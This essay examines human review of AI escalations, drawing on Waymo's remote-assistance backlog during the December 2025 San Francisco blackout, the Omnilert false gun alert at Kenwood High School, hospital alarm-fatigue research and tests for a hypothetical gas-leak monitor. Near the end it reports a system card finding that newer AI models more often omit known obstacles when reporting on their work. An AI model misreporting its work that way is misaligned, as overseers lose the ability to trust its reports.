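Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, and the other companies gave similar assurances. The office considers the Austin incident a reason to doubt those assurances. One failure doesn't prove that the safeguard never works, but the safeguard has a built-in weakness. The software requests help when its reading of a scene is uncertain, so if it can't tell whether a bus has its signals on, it is poorly equipped to detect an agent's mistake about the signals.

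It can still treat the answer as evidence instead of as the truth. The plant's fallible reviewer says "steam" for 10% of leaks and 95% of steam plumes, so that answer divides the odds of gas by 9.5:

| Chance of gas before asking | After the reviewer says "steam" | Cheapest next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | Carry on |
| 10% | 1.2% | Ask a second reviewer |
| 30% | 4.3% | Ask a second reviewer |

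In the last row, carrying on would lead to an average loss of 43, compared with about 8 for a second review. A system that set the chance of gas to zero after the first answer would never ask for that review. If the plume grew, it would also start its estimate over, when it should start from a 4.3% chance of gas.

The table assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, so the second should see evidence the first did not, such as the pressure log or another camera's view.

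When a taxi has stopped at a school bus, waiting another half-minute does little harm, but driving on wrongly could kill a child. It would be reasonable to require a second agent's agreement for the car to leave a safe stop, but not for it to stay there. The same rule would work badly at a junction during a power cut, where every stopped car blocks others.

### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog.

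In a filing with California's public utilities regulator, Waymo wrote that its cars wait until an agent answers, which is usually soon. The company had detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon without notable trouble, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*, reported that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. A city supervisor described fire trucks and buses stuck behind the taxis. According to the SFCTA, the city's transport authority, the surge in requests also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo.

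All of this could have happened without anyone giving a wrong answer. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

The figures in this example of such a backlog are invented, because Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty or how many requests they got. Say 20 reviewers each need 30 seconds per case, so together they clear 40 cases a minute. If 100 cases arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 cases are waiting. A case that joins the queue then will wait 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes. If arrivals drop to 20 a minute at that point, the queue shrinks by 20 a minute and takes another half-hour to clear.

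Waits during normal operation give little warning of how long they can become in a surge. At 20 cases a minute, there is almost no wait. At 38 a minute, 95% of capacity, the average wait is still only about 23 seconds if cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others. Above the capacity of 40 a minute, waits grow for as long as the surge lasts.

A shared cause makes a surge of questions likely. If 1,000 cars each independently have a 2% chance of asking a question in any given minute, reviewers receive an average of 20 questions a minute, and more than 40 in only about one minute in 50,000. A manager could look at months of such records and conclude that 20 reviewers were plenty. But if a power cut raises every car's chance to 10% at the same moment, about 100 questions arrive every minute. Records from average days are therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers a bad day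 requires. The same problem can occur at a plant on a freezing morning, when every vent on the site steams at once.

The public can't judge how close any company is to this limit. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars ask for help. At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled or give a timeline of the blackout (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

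The delays that companies did disclose are the times a signal takes to travel. The average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Signal delay matters a great deal if someone is steering remotely. For a car waiting for permission to move, the time a question spends in the queue matters far more, so a limit on signal delay alone would not have helped in San Francisco. The 15-minute wait in the example is 3,600 times as long as the 250 milliseconds that Waymo reported for its overseas agents.

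**The order of review matters in an overload.** If an answer is useless after two minutes, reviewers who take cases in order of arrival will be two minutes behind after 80 seconds of the surge, and their answers to every case that arrives later will be useless. If expired cases drop out of the queue, all 40 answers a minute can arrive in time. The other 60 cases still need a default, and reviewers should take the cases where an answer would prevent the most harm. Engineers can select these by raising the penalty for a review in the escalation rule, as for the understaffed plant, but software would have to make the adjustment within seconds of the surge.

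Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests for confirmation. The company wrote that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now refining them to suit a larger fleet. It said it was giving every car information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Thousands of requests had been about more or less the same question, whether the lights were out and the junction should be treated as a four-way stop. Waymo could use the power company's data to settle much of that once for all the cars.

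That is a better remedy than hiring enough agents for the worst day of the year, but it has two limits. It covers only power cuts, and the next event to affect many cars at once might be a flood or wildfire smoke. It also uses one piece of information to settle thousands of cases, so an error in that information can affect them all. Each car still has to check for anything the general answer leaves out, such as a police officer directing traffic at a junction where the lights are out.

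A plant could handle the freezing morning in much the same way. The monitor could send one message about thirty steaming vents instead of thirty messages, and separately flag any plume that differs from the rest, for instance because it isn't at a vent or a nearby gas sensor reads high. A real leak could be missed in the group, so the operator's answer of "it's the frost" should apply only to plumes that the frost explains.

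Some remedies have to deal with the cars together. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, pointed out that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first. That's difficult if each agent sees only one car and one question.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, gun-detection software made by the company Omnilert flagged something in a student's hand outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

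| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

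The reviewers judged correctly and took about two minutes. They also had the authority to decide, because under the district's rules its safety department validates or cancels each alert and calls the police only after validating one. Other staff receive the alerts "for awareness purposes". Cancelling the alert stopped the official response, but copies remained on other people's phones, and one of them led to a separate call to the police.

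Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported in November 2025. Five people from the school system and ten from the police had received the alert, according to The Banner, a Maryland news outlet. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the text saying the alert was cancelled. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the grounds.

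The district said it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but the investigators received no attendance records and so could not confirm this. They recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026, and some details of the incident come only from their complaint. They allege that officers with guns drawn ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. (The Banner had separately reported that police drew guns on one student.) They also allege that Omnilert's staff looked at the image first and missed the error, and that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the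 original alert without checking that it was still active, according to *Omnilert*, a page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, according to *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

A screenshot doesn't change after a cancellation, so the claim about the screenshot, if true, explains a lot. A link that always opens the current status would avoid this problem, as long as the status stays visible when the reader zooms in.

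The number of recipients matters because any one of them can start a response. Suppose each has a 1% chance of acting on an alert that somebody else has cancelled. The chance that at least one does so is about 3% with three recipients and 14% with fifteen. But more recipients also make it more likely that somebody is awake to see an alert about a real gun. The district could keep that benefit by alerting the people who decide and notifying the rest only if those people confirm the danger.

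The students' lawyers propose that police dispatch systems log cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that officers learn when a call began with an AI alert. They represent one side of the case, but these measures are sensible, and the dispatcher's check would probably have been enough at Kenwood. The lawyers also want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That should apply only to calls based on the alert itself, because a principal who sees a gun through the window must be able to call the police even if the software shows the alert as canceled.

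At the plant, the equivalent of the principal is a supervisor who reads "possible gas, valve 12" on a phone and orders an evacuation ten minutes after the operator has traced the vapour to a steam vent. The person who gets the question can also have too little authority. If the operator can confirm gas but needs the shift manager's permission to close the line, the operator isn't really the reviewer, and the deadline should include the time it takes to find the manager. The plant should decide in advance who can order what, and the reviewer's answer should go to everyone who got the alert.

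### What an escalation message should contain

A message for the plume by valve 12 might read:

> It is 14:01, and white vapour has been visible at valve 12 since 14:00. The live view and the last 60 seconds are attached. The gas sensor is offline, no steam release is scheduled, and the line is now at half flow. Could you check the line pressure and tell me whether it's normal, falling, or unclear? If it's normal, I'll return to full flow and keep watching. If it's falling, I'll shut the line. If you can't tell, or nobody answers by 14:05, I'll stay at half flow and call the shift manager. The decision is open and belongs to the control-room operator, and this page will update if its status changes. My estimate before your check is that the vapour is probably steam, with about a 1% chance of gas.

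The operator has an advantage over the system because the question is about one fact that the operator can look up and the camera can't show. The agent in Austin, by contrast, was asked to interpret a scene, apparently with no better view than the car had. The operator can also answer "can't tell", so a frozen screen doesn't force them to give a false answer. The message also states what each answer will do, because an operator who knows that "normal" will restore full flow has a reason to double-check the gauge.

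Because of Kenwood, the page includes the time, the status and the name of the person who decides. Someone who receives a forwarded copy can at least see that the case belonged to the control room and that the page may have changed since.

Deciding where to put the system's own estimate is harder. An operator needs it to judge urgency but may also defer to it, and an answer that only repeats the system's guess adds no evidence. *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) alleges that the Kenwood alert stated a 90% probability of a gun. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the software's initial flags, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the district over two years required notifying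 the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one initial flag in 2,500 required notifying the police.

Those figures don't measure how often the software was wrong about a gun, because some alerts involved replicas or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, if the alleged 90% was typical of the alerts that reached the schools, the recipients could learn very little from it about how often they would need the police. Putting the estimate after the question gives the operator some chance to look at the gauge first. A plant that wants a more independent answer could hide the estimate until the operator has responded. It should show an estimate only if someone has checked it against past cases.

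Every extra line in a message takes time to read. If a fuller message raises the time per case from 30 to 45 seconds, the same 20 reviewers clear 27 cases a minute instead of 40, and a surge overwhelms them sooner. The message should therefore open with what the operator needs for the decision and put the history behind a link. Designers should measure reading time with real operators, both late in a night shift and at the start of a day, since attention declines with repetition.

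## Alarm fatigue

How far a reviewer's attention declines probably depends on how many cases arrive and how few are real. Suppose the plant's cameras see 100,000 plumes a day and 10 of them are leaks. The invented detector, which catches 99% of leaks and flags 1% of harmless plumes, would send reviewers about 1,000 false alarms and nearly all of the 10 leaks. At two minutes per case, that is 34 hours of review a day. A reviewer working eight hours without a break would get through 240 cases, two or three of them leaks.

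Alarm fatigue means responding to alarms more slowly, less often or less carefully after many false ones. The term comes up mostly in hospitals, where people use it loosely. A nursing association, quoted in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026), defines it as a form of sensory overload that results in desensitization, which treats the overload and the desensitization as one problem. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) reports that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

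A reviewer is overloaded when too many cases arrive at once. With a hundred open cases, even a reviewer on their first day will be late with most of them, but will catch up when the surge ends. A fatigued reviewer is slow or careless even when only one case is waiting. Hiring more reviewers fixes overload but may do less for fatigue, because each reviewer still finds that 99 of every 100 flags are steam.

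Reasonable distrust is a separate case. A reviewer who expects a flagged plume to be steam is right 99% of the time, and training that person to trust the detector more would be a mistake. If there is no way to check a flag, then under the costs used earlier the reviewer should ignore every such flag, but if a check is available at a cost of 1, ignoring the flag is an error, even if the reviewer's low opinion of the detector is accurate.

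In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said that staff didn't rely on the alerts in their electronic records, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Reducing fatigue would not fix those alerts, which need to be more useful.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from desensitization. They used the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders over three and a half years. Desensitized clinicians should accept a new reminder less often as the months pass, but acceptance didn't decline for the six new reminders that the researchers could follow. Clinicians were, however, 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one they got per visit, and 10%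 less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of visits they handled in a year made no difference.

This looks more like overload within a visit than a slow loss of interest. The figures are correlations, though, and the one for repeats may partly reflect reverse causation, since a reminder is more likely to come back if a clinician declines it.

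### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance on it, which means relaxing when there is no alarm. An operator who checks the line pressure after an alarm is complying, and one who stops watching the camera screens because no alarm has sounded is relying on the system.

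If compliance and reliance are separate, false alarms should weaken compliance and misses should weaken reliance. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite several studies that support this and several in which false alarms affected both.

The difference matters at the plant because the invented detector raises many false alarms but misses very few leaks. Only about one unflagged plume in a million is a leak, so operators have good reason to stop watching the screens. If false alarms weaken only compliance, operators will also stop checking the flags while still trusting the detector when it raises none, and then nobody will be looking for leaks. If false alarms weaken reliance too, operators may go back to watching the screens, but they can't watch 100,000 plumes a day.

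### What hospitals have measured

The best-known alarm count comes from *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014). It reports 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in five San Francisco intensive care units over the 31 days of March 2013. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day made a sound, about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms that signaled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% false.

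That percentage depends heavily on one patient, who produced 45% of the alarms in the study. Many true alarms also needed no treatment. The monitors gave 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, excluding those from a patient whose implant corrected the problem by itself. Only 12 of those 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment.

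Drew and colleagues counted alarms, not responses, so their figures show the conditions for fatigue and not fatigue itself. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, measured responses by filming 36 nurses at a children's hospital. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room or look in after a potentially critical alarm, and compared this with the number of alarms in the previous two hours that had needed no action:

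| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response | General ward, modelled response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The ward is the closest match for the plume detector, because only 1.0% of its alarms needed action. After 80 or more needless alarms, nurses there answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quietest group. But they took 57.6 minutes to answer three quarters, compared with 17.8 minutes in the quietest group. The modelled averages don't show this delay. If that pattern holds at a plant, a manager who tracks the typical response time won't see that the slowest responses are taking much longer.

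The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were. A child whose monitor sounds eighty times in two hours may also need more care, or may have a loose sensor that the nurse already knows about. So the delays may come from fatigue, overload or reasonable distrust of the alarms. A larger study by the same group, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), found responses just as slow. According to *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* in Becker's Hospital Review, 50 of the larger study's 11,745 alarms were actionable, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

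More recent data suggest that staff still respond quickly to the alarms they consider serious when alarms are frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones in 132 seconds. According to the fitted trend, 100 extra alarms an hour would add less than a second to the confirmation time for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the less severe ones. However, confirming an alarm means acknowledging it on the monitor, which a tired nurse can do without thinking about the patient. The researchers also couldn't tell which alarms were false.

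### Students and air traffic controllers

Laboratory experiments can vary the share of true alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were true. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

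Matching is a poor strategy if people choose which alarms to answer at random. When 75% of alarms are true, answering every one is the right response 75% of the time, while answering a random three quarters is right only 62.5% of the time. If the plume detector's reviewers used matching, they would look into about 10 of the 1,010 flags each day and find about one leak every ten days. This is an extrapolation, because no experiment described here tested a rate of true alarms as low as 1%.

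Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range, with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time, in four experiments with 256 people. When participants couldn't check an alarm and at most half of the alarms were true, most participants ignored a significant number of alarms. In another experiment, participants could check an alarm against raw data, which took time away from a second task. This option reduced the neglect "dramatically", even when checking took more work. Adding a further task did change the result, so the option to check helps less when people have too much else to do.

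Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. Across five control centres, 47% of the alerts were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert appeared.

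With only five centres to compare, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But Wickens and colleagues judged whether each alert was true from the aircraft's paths, so their classification did not depend on whether controllers responded. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, instead used the length of alerts and the controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of en-route conflict alerts were nuisances. That is a sensible estimate, but it can't also show that nuisance alerts make controllers stop responding, because the researchers used the lack of a response to help identify nuisances. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief, so this is not clear evidence of fatigue.

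There are at least two plausible reasons why the controllers did better than the nurses and students:

| Setting | Alarms that were real or needed action | How people could check | Response as false alarms increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, no checking | 10% to 90% | No way to check | Many ignored when half or fewer were true |
| Manzey and colleagues, with checking | 10% to 90% | Raw data on request | Far fewer ignored |
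| Bonafide and colleagues, ward | 1% | Go to the room | Slower, especially the slowest quarter |
| Wickens and colleagues | 53% | Radar already in view | No clear change |

One possible explanation is that the controllers' alerts were right about half the time. In an older experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and slowed down when only 25% were. The controllers' alerts may have been accurate enough to stay above a similar threshold. Other controllers get much less reliable alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace were false.

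Controllers also watch the traffic themselves, so an alert is rarely their first or only evidence, whereas a nurse in the corridor has to walk to the room to check. Skill and motivation may matter too, since a controller has more at stake than a student in an experiment. As on the ward, few of the plant's flags are real, but its designers can determine whether people can check them as easily as controllers check alerts.

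### How fatigue changes the threshold

The cost rule assumed that the reviewer misses 10% of real leaks however many cases arrive. If fatigue raises that share and the other figures stay the same, escalating a plume becomes less and less worthwhile:

| Real leaks the reviewer misses | Average cost of escalating at a 1% chance of gas | Escalation range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 0.4% to 32% |
| 30% | 6.5 | 0.5% to 13% |
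| 50% | 8.5 | 0.7% to 8.5% |
| 65% | 10.0 | 1.0% to 6.7% |
| 80% | 11.5 | 1.7% to 5.5% |

When the chance of a leak is 1%, carrying on has an expected loss of 10, so escalation stops being worthwhile once the reviewer misses about 65% of real leaks. A tired reviewer might also dismiss more harmless steam plumes, which would prevent some needless shutdowns. If the reviewer never mistook steam for a leak, the break-even miss rate would rise to 90%.

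A trained operator could have a miss rate of 65% because a late answer counts as a miss. In the intensive care unit that Bonafide and colleagues studied, half of the responses took longer than 6.3 minutes after 30 to 79 needless alarms, and longer than 16 minutes after 80 or more. If a leak might ignite after two minutes, most answers at that pace would come too late. A full-time reviewer would probably be faster, since the nurses had other patients to care for.

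The 65% figure applies to one more plume sent to an already tired reviewer. It is the wrong figure for choosing the threshold, because lowering the threshold also leaves the reviewer less attention for the cases the system was already sending.

Suppose that a strict threshold sends reviewers 100 cases a day, including 8 of the 10 leaks, and that with so few cases they miss 10% of the leaks they see. They catch 7.2 leaks a day. Lowering the threshold sends them the 1,010 cases from the start of this example, which include 9.9 leaks. To catch as many leaks as before, they can miss at most 27%. If the tenfold increase in cases raises their miss rate to 40%, they catch only 5.9. A designer who lowers the threshold without accounting for reviewers' limited attention can therefore reduce the number of leaks caught.

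The plant can't look up how its reviewers' miss rate changes with the number of cases. Most of the hospital studies measured delays or counted alarms, and none measured how many real dangers staff dismissed at each alarm volume. Engineers would have to test their own reviewers at several case volumes and use the results to choose the threshold.

### Sending fewer cases

Hospitals have tried many ways to reduce alarms, but the evidence that they work is modest. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed thirteen publications on noise and alarms. It found that benefits varied, combining several measures had no proven advantage, and there was little evidence on whether improvements last.

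An alarm budget limits how many cases each reviewer gets in a shift, and the system adjusts its threshold to stay within the limit. The strict threshold above amounts to a budget of 100 cases a day, which leaves two leaks a day unreviewed. Random checks would rarely find these leaks. If reviewers checked 20 randomly chosen unflagged plumes a day, they would find one about every seven years. To learn how many leaks its budget misses, the plant has to trace leaks it discovers in other ways back to the camera footage. The budget should also increase when the sensors show that danger has become more common, because a fixed budget would leave the most leaks unreviewed on the worst day.

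Adjusting the settings that trigger alarms is the best-tested way to reduce their number. A non-randomised experiment summarised in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026) changed the limits for heart and breathing rates by 15% and reported 43% fewer needless alarms without compromising safety. But fewer alarms don't guarantee that staff respond better to the rest. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default settings and ordinary training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue in one intensive care unit.

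Waiting briefly before sounding an alarm can eliminate alarms that would resolve on their own. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (Masabo, Waswa and colleagues, 2026) reports 565,413 alarms from 49 babies in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. The paper cites earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut alarms by 70%, but the study's devices were already set to a 15-second delay, so it's hard to tell how much a delay would help there. At the plant, a delay would also leave less time to stop a leak.

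**Repeated alarms often come from a few sources.** One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a heart rate of about 130 to 135 when the alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. If one badly packed valve caused 45% of the plant's false alarms, combining its flags into one running case would save about 15 of the 34 hours of review. As with the steaming vents, a real leak could go unnoticed among the combined flags, so the case has to reopen if the plume grows, moves or coincides with a drop in pressure.

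*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018), a randomised trial at a children's hospital, tested a similar idea. Staff on four units discussed the patients with the most alarms at a regular safety meeting, while four other units carried on as usual. The units with meetings had two fewer alarms per patient per day, but the plausible range was from seven fewer to six more. Staff discussed less than one patient per unit per day, which may be why so little changed. The children they discussed had 97 fewer alarms a day afterwards than children they didn't discuss. Part of that drop may be chance, because staff picked children on days with unusually many alarms, and the next day would often have been quieter anyway.

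A second automatic check can remove far more. Suppose the gas sensor from the earlier example, which reads high for 90% of leaks and 2% of steam plumes, makes errors unrelated to the camera's. If only flags with a high gas reading go to a person, the daily queue falls from 1,010 cases to 29, of which about 9 are leaks, and daily review time falls from 34 hours to one.

The sensor rejects one real leak a day. If reviewers miss 10% of the rest, the plant catches 8.0 leaks a day. Reviewers who saw all 1,010 flags would catch more only if they missed fewer than 19% of the leaks. The cost rule also supports dropping the flags with low readings, as it did in the earlier example. All of this depends on independent errors, and a second model watching the same camera view would probably not make errors independent of the first model's.

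A second check that learns should be trained on what each plume turned out to be. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) lists proposed remedies that include software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and suppresses some accordingly. If similar software were trained on a tired reviewer's answers, it would learn to hide the leaks that the reviewer dismisses.

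### Keeping attention on the rest

Grading alarms by urgency lets people answer the worst ones first, as the Swedish staff clearly did, but it leaves the less severe ones waiting longer. A quarter of their less severe alarms went unconfirmed for more than about 15 minutes. If an alarm for a plume with a 1% chance of being gas were given the lower grade, it might go unanswered until well after a leak had ignited. Such an alarm would need its own holding action and deadline.

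Grading alarms by urgency also doesn't stop extra alarms from disrupting other work. Colcombe's dissertation compared two-stage and three-stage alerts about conflicts between aircraft. The third stage did not make up for the harm that a lower alert threshold did to people's other tasks. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* describes grading medication alerts by urgency as feasible, but the evidence comes only from single-site studies.

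Showing reviewers the evidence has the best experimental support. Manzey and colleagues found that people ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them. The check has to be quick. If a picture and a pressure reading on one screen let a reviewer decide in 30 seconds instead of two minutes, the 1,010 cases take about eight hours instead of 34. Written guidance seems to help less. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that after nurses received a manual on managing alarms, the share they handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half were still not handled effectively.

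Seeding means slipping cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue. Adding 20 recorded leaks a day would take 40 minutes of review and raise the share of leaks in the queue from 1% to 3%, which might keep reviewers more alert. The plant could also use the recorded leaks to measure how often reviewers miss one. After a week, it would have reviewers' answers on 140 known leaks, enough to estimate a 10% miss rate to within about five percentage points. Measuring the miss rate from real leaks would take longer, because the plant may not find out about the ones that reviewers dismissed.

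The seeded leaks have to be as varied and as faint as real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the recordings and the measured miss rate will be too low. Reviewers who know about the seeding may also start to assume that an alarming case is probably a test. With 20 seeded leaks and 10 real ones a day, they would be right two times out of three. The plant should therefore reveal which cases were tests only after the reviewer has answered, and its software should stop answers to test cases from closing a valve.

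## Testing escalation before deployment

Engineers can also use recorded cases with known answers to test the monitor before anyone relies on it. They should start with the tests that take the least effort, so that a monitor has to pass on saved footage before it takes up reviewers' time, and pass with reviewers before it watches a live gas line.

### Matched cases

Take ten seconds of footage showing white vapour beside valve 12, with the gas sensor offline and no steam release scheduled. That case is ambiguous. Small changes to the logs make it clear, much as Pramono and colleagues changed one thing in each pair of simulated videos:

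| What the logs show | Kind of case | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor offline, no permit | Ambiguous | Escalate, with the line at half flow |
| Sensor offline, permit for a steam release | Clear and harmless | Carry on |
| Sensor reads high, no permit | Clear and dangerous | Shut the line, then report |
| Sensor reads high, permit for a steam release | Clear and dangerous | Shut the line, then report |

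The last row catches a monitor that has learned to treat a permit as proof of steam.

The vapour looks the same in all four cases, so a monitor could get them right from the logs alone. The test also needs sets of cases with identical logs and different pictures, such as vapour drifting from a vent and vapour jetting from a pipe joint. Engineers can check these sets by blanking out the pictures. If the monitor still beats chance, it is using some other clue, such as a timestamp or a file name.

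People should help judge which cases are ambiguous, whereas *HumblePRM* used only models to do this for its test images. A plant could show five experienced operators exactly the data the monitor receives in each case and have them separately answer "steam", "gas" or "can't tell". If they split, or most of them can't tell, the case counts as ambiguous. Some undecidable cases would still look clear, because five operators guessing between steam and gas would all agree one time in 16. Models can classify the cases as well, and if they split where the operators agree, someone should check whether either group overlooked a detail.

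Each test case needs two labels, one for what the evidence supports and one for what the plume turned out to be. If a repair crew later found that an ambiguous plume was steam, the monitor was still right to escalate it. Engineers should use the first label to count needless escalations and the second to count misses.

### What to measure

Suppose three monitors each face 100 harmless, 100 dangerous and 100 ambiguous cases, and each gives the right response to 270 of the 300. The costs below use the earlier figures for the fallible reviewer, and assume that an ambiguous plume has a 1% chance of being gas:

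| Monitor | Its 30 errors | Accuracy | Extra cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Escalates harmless steam | 90% | 105 |
| B | Carries on with ambiguous plumes | 90% | 165 |
| C | Carries on with clear leaks | 90% | 30,000 |

The test set contains far more leaks than the plant does, which makes monitor C look like the worst by far. At 100,000 plumes a day, monitor A would send nearly 30,000 pointless messages, at a cost of more than 100,000. Monitor C would dismiss about three of the day's ten leaks, at a cost of 3,000. Neither is fit for release, and the accuracy figure reveals neither problem. Accuracy can hide problems in real models too. In tests by Pramono and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro matched the best accuracy on answerable videos, at 72%, but abstained on only 18% of the unanswerable ones.

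It's better to report several measures separately. Miss counts can only be compared fairly at a fixed review budget, because a monitor can always miss fewer leaks by sending more plumes to people. Engineers should set each candidate's threshold so that it sends the same number of cases, say 100 a day, and then count the leaks it neither shut down for nor sent to a person. They should report needless escalations per day and for the worst hour, since a daily average hides a surge.

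The time to escalate runs from the first frame that shows the vapour until the message appears on the reviewer's screen. A monitor that checks five times, ten seconds apart, uses half of the 80 seconds available for an answer before it alerts the reviewer. The average time is of little use, because it can be 30 seconds even when one leak in ten takes three minutes. Plant operators need to know the share of leaks for which the message left the reviewer enough time.

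The last measure is whether the message names the missing evidence. Engineers can grade this easily in cases they built, because they know what they removed. They can disconnect the gas sensor in half of the cases and leave it working in the other half, which catches both messages that omit a real fault and messages that report a nonexistent one.

Current models sometimes omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that two models released in November were more likely to do this than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's announcement of the models adds that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions, so the plant should grade messages with the exact prompt it will use.

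Models can grade most of the messages if people check a sample. When Pramono and colleagues had models sort other models' failures into types, their labels matched human labels 93.1% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other (93.8%).

### How many dangerous cases

If a monitor misses a share m of leaks, its chance of catching all n independent leaks in a test is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if the monitor catches all of 3,000 leaks, we can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

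Passing such a test is hard even for a good monitor. One with a true miss rate of 1 in 3,000, three times better than it needs to be, has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 leaks without a miss. A larger test can allow a few misses and still support the same claim:

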